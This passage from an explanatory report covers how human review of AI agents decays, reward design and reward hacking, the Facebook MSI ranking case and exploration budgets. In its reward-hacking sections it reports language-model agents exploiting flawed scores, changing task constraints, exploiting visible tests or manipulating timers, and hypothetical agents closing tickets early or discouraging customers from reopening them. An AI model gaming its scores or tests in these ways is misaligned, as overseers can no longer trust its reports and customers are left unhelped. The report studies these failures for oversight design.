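Surprisingly, developers reversed or repaired merged changes at about the same rate as before. Perhaps human review had never prevented many of the faults that lead to a reversal, or the automated reviewers caught enough of them to compensate. The damage may also take longer to show or be of another kind. He and colleagues note that review spreads knowledge of the code as well as finding defects, and reversal rates would not capture a loss of that knowledge. An approval without comment may also mean that the change was fine. The evidence here clearly shows that review declined,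 but it does not establish what harm followed.

The exact size of the effect on output is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged experiments, and the researchers regard the effects as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. The study is still good evidence of how people approve work under a heavy load, because it covers more than two years at one firm and records what reviewers did instead of asking them.

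Public code shows something similar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and that rate hardly changed over the period. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain most of it. Among contributors the paper classes as fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. People who produce code in bulk therefore seem to have received less review even before coding agents came into use.

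Review may also be least thorough where it would be most useful. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. Among these, changes from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Such changes would seem to need more scrutiny, since a newcomer is less likely to notice when an agent has misunderstood how a project works.

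### How approval decays

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities a supervisor needs. Part of this is approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click to let an agent continue stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Part is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They also describe anchoring, in which a person who sees the system's answer before forming her own view is more likely to agree with it.

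The problem gets worse as agents improve. An approver at the retailer who handles 240 refunds a day will see two or three bad ones if the agents get 1% wrong. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, she will see one about every four days. At that rate, a clerk who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time, so a manager who counts approvals can't tell her from a colleague who reads every order. She also gets almost no feedback that would teach her to look harder.

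*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, dealt largely with industrial control rooms, where automation does the routine work and operators step in when it fails. Operators lose their skills because they rarely use them, and they understand less of what the plant is doing because they have not been running it. Bainbridge also cited earlier studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A person supervising agents may instead have far too much on the display, although most of it is equally uneventful.

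Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and add a feedback loop. Developers train many models on human feedback. If that feedback includes careless approvals, training can reward whatever tired reviewers let through, and the next agent may be harder to supervise. This is plausible, though they present it as a potential problem. Their position paper draws on research from many fields, including aviation and essay writing with chatbots, and much of what it cites on coding agents consists of interviews and developers' own accounts. It makes a convincing case that approval can decay, but gives no rate of decay.

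An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human approval more directly. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so having a person make the final decision did not remove the discrimination. Fatigue need not be the explanation, since more time would not have helped a reviewer who did not clearly know what to reject. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

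### What experienced supervisors do instead

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work at least weekly, most of them daily. Besides approving actions and reviewing results, the developers set up controls before giving the agent its task, planned the work with it, and watched it as it ran. Much of their oversight therefore took place before the agent acted, which is also when a fleet operator has the most influence.

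These developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this study, give more examples from it. Some developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do, and some felt so distant from the code that they struggled to find and fix even simple faults. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers' approach as efficient, not perfect, oversight.

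Shortcuts like this are often reasonable. A test takes seconds and catches many faults, and a developer who reads every line loses most of the time the agent saved. But a test only covers what somebody thought to test, and often the agent wrote the test too. A clerk at the retailer would be taking a similar shortcut if she approved every refund that was below the limit and had a delivery record attached. She would nearly always be right, but if an agent started attaching the wrong records, she would miss the errors.

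Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the study sought out heavy users. It can show that these habits exist among people who know the technology well, but not how common they are. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more trouble.

### Two readings of auto-approval

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but the user can choose to have all actions approved automatically. In Anthropic's autonomy study, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

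On a pessimistic reading, this is approval fatigue, and people turned off the prompts because they were tired of clicking. They still interrupt fewer than one turn in ten, and many of those interruptions do not catch a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally.

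Anthropic interprets the same figures as a change in how users oversee agents. Users who approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they have little reason to interrupt. Once they let the agent run, they have to step in when something goes wrong, so a rising interruption rate suggests that they are still watching. On this view, oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and approving each action is one laborious way to do it.

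The figures are evidence against the crudest version of complacency, in which users stop paying attention, because such users would interrupt less. They don't show that users were paying attention to the right things. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, and that the default setting pushes new users towards approval. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusual, and may have worked this way from the start. The study did not measure how many harmful actions got through under each method, which one would need to know to choose between the readings.

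A coding session is also very different from a fleet. Developers can test code before releasing it, and Anthropic warns that the shift may be slower or look different where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. A user can interrupt an agent she is watching, but the retailer's operator has 5,000 agents and is not watching any of them. People also seem to be less involved in complex tasks, where an agent has more room to go wrong. On Anthropic's public interface, which other companies build on, some human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

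### Asking less often, and asking better

The simplest remedy is to send people fewer requests. Suppose 30 of the retailer's 3,000 daily refunds are wrong, and one clerk has eight hours to review them. If she reviews all 3,000, she has 9.6 seconds for each and might catch 10% of the bad ones, or three. If she reviews only 240, she has two minutes for each and might catch 80% of the bad ones among them. A random 240 would include two or three bad refunds, and she would catch about two, slightly fewer than if she reviewed everything. If a rule selects 240 that include half of the bad refunds, she would catch twelve.

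The catch rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. With these numbers, the 240 refunds must include about four of the 30 bad ones for the clerk to do better than she did by glancing at everything. Most of the benefit comes from picking the right cases, including when an automated monitor picks them. Some developers already hand part of this selection to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 25% of respondents used AI to decide which changes within a pull request deserved their attention, and 13% used it to decide which pull requests did.

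Bainbridge's problem gets worse as requests become rarer, because the clerk has less practice and less idea of what normal work looks like. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build in points where the person has to stop and think, and that employers rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and keep up their skills in the underlying work. The retailer could have each clerk handle some complaints from start to finish every week without an agent. That would look less efficient, and a manager under pressure to cut costs would probably drop it first.

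Anthropic warns regulators against requiring approval of every action, arguing that this creates friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when people use them with fewer interruptions. Its position is compatible with Mitchell and colleagues' proposal, since pausing before ten serious decisions is very different from pausing before 3,000 routine ones. The evidence from He and colleagues gives Anthropic's position some support, because reviewers with twice as much to approve increasingly approved it without comment.

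Batching similar requests also saves the clerk from having to recall the context for each one. If a request takes 4 minutes, of which 1.5 are for picking up the context, ten similar requests take 40 minutes one at a time and 26.5 minutes together. The clerk can also compare them and notice, for example, that several refunds are going to the same address. But batching causes delay. If a request comes in every six minutes, the first of the ten has to wait 54 minutes. The clerk may also be tempted to approve all ten with one click, so the interface should probably make her decide each case separately, even when she sees them together. Batching suits requests that can wait an hour, such as refunds, but not urgent ones, such as when an agent is currently deleting files.

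The remaining remedy is a short list of actions that always need a person's approval. The list has to take account of how much harm an action can do as well as whether anyone can undo it, because irreversibility alone could select too many actions. Irreversible actions seem to be rare overall. Anthropic estimates that they made up 0.8% of the tool calls on its public interface. At that rate, the retailer's 40,000 daily decisions would need 320 approvals, or about eleven hours' work at two minutes each. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and the retailer's agents write to all 5,000 customers every day. Approving those messages at the same pace would take 21 clerks.

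For the retailer, a workable list might consist of refunds above $100 and account closures for suspected fraud. If there are 150 such refunds a day at two minutes each and three closures at ten minutes each, one clerk needs five and a half hours, which leaves enough time in her day to handle urgent cases promptly. Because the account closures are serious and few, she can also counter anchoring by reading the customer's history and writing down her own decision before she opens the agent's recommendation.

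## Setting the reward function

With that short list, the clerk sees about 150 of the retailer's 5,000 daily complaints. What happens to the rest depends largely on the score used as a proxy for the retailer's aims, and agents can usually raise that score in ways the operator didn't intend.

### Reward, return and objective

A reward function gives a number to each action an agent takes in a given situation. The agent's return is the total over a whole run:

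return = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and its expected return is the average return over all the runs it could produce. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return, so any single reward matters only through its effect on the total.

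*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy with poor results by the true measure. In one of its examples, software playing a boat-racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of following the track. People do it too, as when a university rejects its best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

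An agent's "reward" or "objective" can mean a training reward, a selection score or a goal in an instruction. To apply a training reward, engineers run the agent many times, score each run and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, whatever instruction it later receives. Operators use a selection score to pick the best of several drafts of a letter, or of several versions of the fleet's instructions, without changing the model. A goal in an instruction, such as "deal with yesterday's complaints fairly and at reasonable cost", need not involve a number, and the agent has to interpret it.

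The model's developer controls the training reward. Most firms that deploy language-model agents rent the model, so they can change only the selection score and the instruction. The main exception is reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the developer further trains a copy of the model using the customer's scoring rule. Without it, if a model has learned in training to end conversations quickly, the retailer can tell its agents not to, but it can't remove the tendency.

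Selection can also lead to reward hacking, even without training. If the operator compares twenty versions of the instruction by complaints closed per hour, the winner may be one that happens to make agents hurry customers, although nobody wrote it for that purpose.

### A score for closed tickets

Suppose the retailer's agents score 1 point for each complaint, or ticket, they close, minus 0.02 points for each minute they spend on it. Fixing the customer's problem takes 20 minutes and earns 0.60 points. Closing the ticket prematurely, by sending general advice and marking the problem as solved, takes 2 minutes and earns 0.96 points.

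The operator notices that customers reopen 5% of tickets after an honest fix and 40% after a premature closure, so the natural remedy is a penalty, p, for every reopened ticket. The honest fix scores higher when

0.60 − 0.05p > 0.96 − 0.40p

which requires p to exceed 0.36 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.03. The operator sets it at 1.1.

| | Honest fix | Premature closure |
|---|---|---|
| Time per ticket | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
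| Score without a penalty | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Chance that the customer reopens the ticket | 5% | 40% |
| Score with a penalty of 1.1 | 0.545 | 0.52 |
| Score per hour with a penalty of 1.1 | 1.6 | 15.6 |

The last row shows how easy it is to choose a reward without first working out what the return adds up. If each agent handles one ticket and shuts down, its return is the score for that ticket, and the penalty is just large enough. But if an agent works through an endless queue, its return adds up over the hour. It can close 30 tickets prematurely in the time it takes to fix three, so the penalty would have to exceed about 2.28 for fixing tickets to earn the higher return.

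A larger penalty also gives agents more reason to prevent customers from reopening tickets. An agent could write that the decision is final, or send the customer a long form. If such tricks reduce reopening after premature closures from 40% to 10%, the penalty has to exceed 7.2 even for agents that handle one ticket each. At that level, an honest fix that takes 40 minutes has a negative expected score, so an agent does better by leaving difficult tickets open. If the tricks reduce reopening to 5%, no penalty is large enough. Replacing the penalty with a ceiling on the reopening rate would leave the same weakness, because agents could use the same tricks to stay under it.

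The retailer wants to solve customers' problems, and a reopened ticket is only one sign that it hasn't. Of every 100 customers whose tickets the agents close too early, 60 never reopen them. Some have solved the problem themselves and others have given up, but the score is the same in both cases.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

Employers have had this problem for much longer. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, study an employee who divides her effort among several tasks, some harder to measure than others. If she cares how much she works in total but not which tasks she works on, she will put her effort where an extra hour pays best. A clerk who earns a bonus for each ticket she closes, and nothing for finding out what went wrong, therefore has a reason to stop investigating. The bonus makes her worse at the job as a whole, even if the employer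 counts closed tickets perfectly.

This explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and staff would respond strongly to incentives. The fixed wage removes the reason to neglect unmeasured work, and many people do some of that work willingly. For the same reason, an employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives, and the others to someone whose pay doesn't depend on measured output.

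AI agents earn no wages and don't tire, but training and selection can have the same effect, because they favour whatever raises the score, and time spent on anything else lowers it. The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is to leave closures out of training and selection, and rely on the instruction and what the model already learned from its developer. The retailer could do this for disputed refunds and keep a strict score for tracing parcels, whose location is easy to check. Whether leaving closures out works for disputed refunds depends on how well the agents fill gaps in their instructions.

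### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if some policy A has a higher expected return than some policy B on the proxy but a lower one on the true reward. The original ticket score is hackable by this definition, because closing tickets prematurely scores higher than fixing the problems, even though fixing them is better for the retailer.

They illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot earns a reward for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable. If it earns a reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Small changes in what the owner wants can also matter. A proxy that gives 1 point for each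 room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen (2 points to 1) but is worth less to the owner (2.5 to 3).

Their main result is that if an agent may follow any policy, including one that chooses at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same value. The argument is simple for an agent that can pick a policy at random before each run. Such an agent can follow the best policy in some share of runs and the worst in the rest. Suppose a third policy is as good as following the best policy in 70% of runs by the true reward, but only as good as following it in 50% of runs by the proxy. Then following the best policy in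 60% of runs scores higher than the third policy on the proxy but lower on the true reward. To rule out such cases, the two percentages have to match for every policy, which makes the two rankings identical.

If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always at least one useful proxy that is unhackable without being a perfect copy of the true ranking. This helps an operator who only selects among existing policies. For example, people can judge a sample of complaints handled under each of five versions of the fleet's instructions and compare their ranking with the score's. If the rankings never conflict, and the samples were large enough to trust, the score is safe for choosing among those five, but a sixth version would need a new check. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that people should restrict the available policies or limit how hard they optimise,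 and should validate a trained policy before deploying it.

The definition is arguably too strict, as they admit, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if an agent would never find the offending policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test closer to what an operator worries about. The test uses a reference policy, such as the way the fleet works today, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this weaker definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that correcting a proxy with feedback can rule out such hacking. The retailer's reopening penalty also corrected a proxy, but had no such guarantee.

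### An objective that leaves something out

An unchanged score may also work well for months and then start to cause harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains this with a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but the agent's objective covers only some of them. Because resources are finite, more of one attribute eventually means less of another.

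Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of all four, while the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7:

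| | Start | After some optimisation | After more | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement, each | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7.07 |
| Diversity and well-being, each | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Objective | 2 | 10 | 14 | 14.1 |
| True value | 16 | 20 | 16 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then falls below where it began. Anyone who checked early would be reassured. In this example, the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, continued optimisation pushes the true value below any given level, whichever attributes the designers included. The proof assumes that too large a change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which seems reasonable for most things people want.

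The paper also shows how a person can avoid this by updating the objective. At the start, a little more revenue is worth far more than the diversity it uses up, so the objective should consist of revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, no further trade is worth making, and someone who stops the optimisation there gets a value of 20, the most these resources allow. More generally, repeatedly replacing the objective with the attributes that currently matter most guarantees improvement at every step, but only under certain conditions.

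One condition is that the agent is efficient, meaning it sacrifices other attributes only as much as it must to improve its objective. Otherwise, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch the agent off immediately. The retailer's fleet could easily violate this condition, for instance by sending curt letters that upset customers and save no time.

The operator must also know which attributes currently matter most, including ones the score omits because they are hard to measure. A rough ranking is enough, and regular conversations with a few dozen customers might provide it.

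The fleet must also not change things faster than the operator can react. Agents that settle 5,000 complaints a day will have settled 150,000 before a monthly review. But the operator has more influence over this condition than over the others. If the agents don't learn while they work, their behaviour changes mainly when someone retrains the model, edits the instruction or selects a new version. The company can make these changes slowly and try them on a few hundred customers first.

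Finally, the agents must not obstruct attempts to change the objective or turn them off. An ordinary company fleet probably meets this condition most of the time, but a child agent that keeps running with an old goal after its parent has stopped would violate it.

A careful operator can therefore largely meet these conditions but can't guarantee efficiency, so the proof does not apply to a real fleet. It is still a good reason to revise the objective on a schedule, even when the figures look excellent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimisation is safe if the agent holds constant everything the objective omits, but they concede that this is difficult when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

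### How experts write rewards

Even a simple reward function is easy to get wrong. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, write one for a very small problem. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The aim is to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

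An obvious solution was to give the agent 1 point for each step on which it is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from this rule. Yet 97% of participants wrote a more complicated reward function, usually to reward progress such as drinking, and 53% finished with one that failed to encode the task. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the functions worked, but only 47% still worked when food and water were in opposite corners.

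One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at every step and avoids the risk of a long walk to the food, even though each number looks sensible on its own.

Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants judged how good each situation was in itself, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. A designer makes the same mistake by setting the reopening penalty for a single ticket when the agent accumulates its score by the hour.

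Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, but trial and error did not reliably lead them to the best one. Booth and colleagues examined 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layout. Of these, 15 had abandoned a function that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted. In a separate computer experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, then ranked them again after changing only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was just 0.07. An operator who has tuned a score to one model may also need to test it again when the developer replaces the model, though nobody has shown that language-model agents are as sensitive to such changes as these small learning programs.

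The experiment covered a single toy task, and some participants were undergraduates. But experts seem to work in a similar way, since 92% of the 24 practitioners the researchers surveyed had used trial and error for their latest reward function. Unlike a fleet operator, the participants knew exactly what counted as success and could measure it.

### Agents that exploit their scores

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often language-model agents exploit flaws in a score by giving them tools and tasks that they could either solve or cheat on. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with several models just below 1%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on harder versions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold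 for a model the retailer would rent today.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, and V3 had an exploit rate of only 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, regards the comparison between them as suggestive evidence about the effect of this training within one model family. It warns against pooling rates from different tests, because the rates depend on the task and on the software around the model. The same caution applies to individual reports, such as the evaluation organisation METR's accounts of models that exploited visible tests or manipulated the timer measuring their speed. A useful report would state how many runs the researchers did, whether the agent could inspect the scoring code, what counted as an exploit and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

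*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight ordinary models with reinforcement learning on an imperfect proxy, and only two learned to exploit it. This supports the idea that a model's existing behaviour can persist for a while under a flawed score. After a round of fine-tuning that introduced some tendency to hack, the models still began reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero, but most learned to exploit the proxy within 100 steps, and two had hacking rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B never learned to exploit it. These were small models, but a firm that buys reinforcement fine-tuning should take the result seriously, because a test before reinforcement learning would have found almost nothing wrong.

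Agents can also discover exploits without training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play a series of text games with built-in exploits while keeping a memory of earlier games. Three of the models used the exploits. They often needed several wins and losses to find one, but a model that had used an exploit once almost certainly used it again. The experiment was small, with 20 runs per model. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the retailer should worry more about an orchestrator that remembers thousands of complaints than about a sub-agent that handles one and shuts down. A short trial could also miss the problem, since an agent may find the exploit only after the trial is over.

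### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Facebook's News Feed, the personalised stream of posts that users scroll through, is the best-documented case of a badly chosen score in a very large system. In January 2018, the company changed how it ranked these posts. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, said the aim was for users to connect more with people and consume less media in isolation. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but to value that time more.

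The company had another reason, which it publicised less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had been falling throughout 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually leave.

Facebook's new measure was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, a message or a reshare with text was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. MSI was a selection score, since it determined which posts people saw.

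To set the weights, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, as KEYT reports, and combined the answers with its own experiments. But the ranking software could only count interactions, and a furious argument produces many long comments. A post by the online publisher BuzzFeed, titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the post or each other. If half of those comments counted as significant, they scored as much as 240,000 likes, before any multipliers.

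The change partly worked, according to Facebook's own figures. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on the site, as the company had predicted, and that the decline in comments had slowed. The number of daily users mostly improved. Posts shared by close contacts were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful.

In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. In the autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that its ranking rewarded divisive posts and put his staff under pressure to make bad content. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread further. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Nieman Lab (2021) summarised a 2019 report which found that the change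 had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns. In this case the ranking software worked as designed, and it was mostly people who adapted to the score.

Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that, from 2017, Facebook gave each emoji reaction, including "angry", the weight of five likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the headline because "love" and "haha" counted for just as much. But weighting the reactions equally was a mistake, because they did not mean the same thing. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

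Totals would not have shown this. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points per click, "angry" added only about 3% to the points from likes. Those points did harm because they were concentrated on particular posts.

Penalties failed as well, because scores had no upper bound. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, which was enough for an average post with a few hundred points. But a few posts reached a billion, and half a billion points still put a post at the top of the feed. Some users also exploited the formula by leaving comments that consisted of a single full stop, each of which counted as much as 15 likes until the company stopped counting them.

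Facebook took years to correct the weights, starting in 2018, when it cut the value of every reaction to four likes. In 2019 staff proposed lower values for the angry reaction, but the company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. In 2020 it cut every reaction to one and a half likes, and in September it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. According to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. They were as active on the site as before, so the harmful weight had apparently brought Facebook no benefit that its staff could measure, at least by the end.

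This evidence varies in strength. The documents come from inside the company, but reporters chose what to quote, and Gizmodo, which published some of them, calls the record fragmented. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but this followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could explain much of it. A Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, and the documents don't show that it did. The results of setting the angry weight to zero are stronger evidence, because Facebook changed the weight and then observed what users saw. However, it altered other signals around the same time, and the reports don't give the size of the effects.

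Facebook had much of what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's repair requires. It surveyed users, its researchers identified what the score left out, and it could change a weight at any time. It still took about three years to remove the points for anger, partly because of how the company judged proposed fixes. In spring 2020, it stopped boosting civic and health posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and early tests showed less false content. When staff asked to extend the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

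Facebook was thus judging a correction to the score partly by whether it lowered the score. The retailer would make the same mistake if it dropped the reopening penalty because fewer tickets closed. The retailer's operator needs evidence from outside the score to decide whether the penalty is working. For instance, the operator could phone a hundred random customers a month later and ask whether anyone ever fixed their problem.

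## Setting the exploration budget

Suppose the phone calls show that many customers are still unhappy after a cash refund. A voucher with a personal apology might work better, but the retailer has no records of how customers respond to one, because its agents have always paid cash. To find out, the operator has to set an exploration budget that lets agents offer the voucher to some customers.

### Cash or voucher

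Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. Someone chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, and each time sees only the payoff of the option chosen. Exploitation means picking the option with the best results so far, while exploration means picking another one to learn more about it.

Say that 60% of customers who get cash order again within a week, and 70% of those who get a voucher do, though nobody at the retailer knows either figure. The standard measure of performance is regret, the gap between what the best option would have earned and what the choices actually made can be expected to earn:

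regret after n choices = n × μ* − the sum of the average payoffs of the options chosen

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best option. The retailer pays 3,000 refunds a day, so a fleet that always pays cash adds 300 lost customers to its regret every day.

A greedy fleet tries each option once, then always picks the one with the better average. If the first cash customer comes back and the first voucher customer doesn't, cash has an average of 100% and vouchers have 0%. The cash average then falls towards 60% but never reaches zero, so the agents never offer another voucher. The probability of this start is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives the same explanation for why a greedy rule's regret generally grows in proportion to the number of choices made. Starting with 100 customers on each option would cut the risk to less than 2%, but the fleet would still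 not notice if customers' tastes changed a year later.

The simplest remedy is the epsilon-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the option with the best average, and with probability ε it picks one at random. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) notes that the random pick can also land on the option with the best average. With two options, an operator who wants 1% of customers to get the one with the lower average must set ε at 2%.

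At that setting, 30 customers a day get a voucher even if the first voucher went badly. The voucher average soon exceeds the cash average, and the fleet switches to vouchers. After that, the 30 daily trials are cash payments, and regret grows by three customers a day instead of 300.

With a fixed budget, regret keeps growing because the fleet never stops experimenting. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a version in which ε shrinks over time and regret grows only logarithmically. The rule is ε = K ÷ (d² × t), where K is the number of options, t is the number of choices so far, and d is a number smaller than the gap between the best option and the next best. For the retailer, with d = 0.08, every choice is random for the first 312 customers, about 1% are random by the tenth day and 0.1% by the hundredth. But to choose d safely, the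 operator has to know something about the gap, which the experiment was meant to measure. A small fixed budget is cruder, but the fleet keeps testing the options at the same rate.

The minimum exploration budget depends on the difference the operator wants to detect. Telling 70% from 60% with reasonable confidence takes about 84 vouchers, or three days at 30 a day. Detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 8,400, or 280 days. If the operator needs that answer within a month, the budget has to be 10%.

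Companies already use bandits to shorten such tests. In an ordinary A/B test, a company decides in advance what share of customers will see each version and when the test will end. DoorDash then has to keep serving the worse version until the planned date, as Huang and Weinstein (2025) point out in *Accelerating experimentation at DoorDash with a multi-armed bandit platform*.

### What the trials cost

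A larger company might run a fleet that takes two million decisions a day. With an exploration budget of 1%, 20,000 of them are experimental. If each loses $0.30 on average compared with the usual choice, exploration costs $6,000 a day. That is 0.3 cents per decision across the whole fleet, so even a tiny lasting improvement would pay for it.

Now suppose that one experimental decision in 10,000 goes badly wrong and costs $50,000, perhaps because an agent tried a quicker way to merge duplicate accounts and destroyed a business customer's order history. The company can expect two such failures a day, which adds $100,000 a day.

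| | Trials per day | Ordinary losses | Rare losses | Total per day | Worst single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% budget | 20,000 | $6,000 | $100,000 | $106,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.1% budget | 2,000 | $600 | $10,000 | $10,600 | $50,000 |
| 1% budget, no loss above $500 | 20,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 | $500 |

The exploration budget limits the number of trials but not how much each one can lose. Cutting the budget by 90% reduces the expected cost but gives up most of the learning, and a single trial can still lose $50,000. Capping the loss from any one decision, with the cap enforced outside the agents, costs less and keeps all 20,000 trials.

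The operator may not know that the rare losses exist. A pilot of 1,000 experimental decisions has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and in that case the average loss would appear to be $0.30 when the true figure is $5.30. Before setting the percentage, the operator should ask what the worst thing an agent could do in one trial is, because the average from a short pilot cannot show this.

### A floor under the running total

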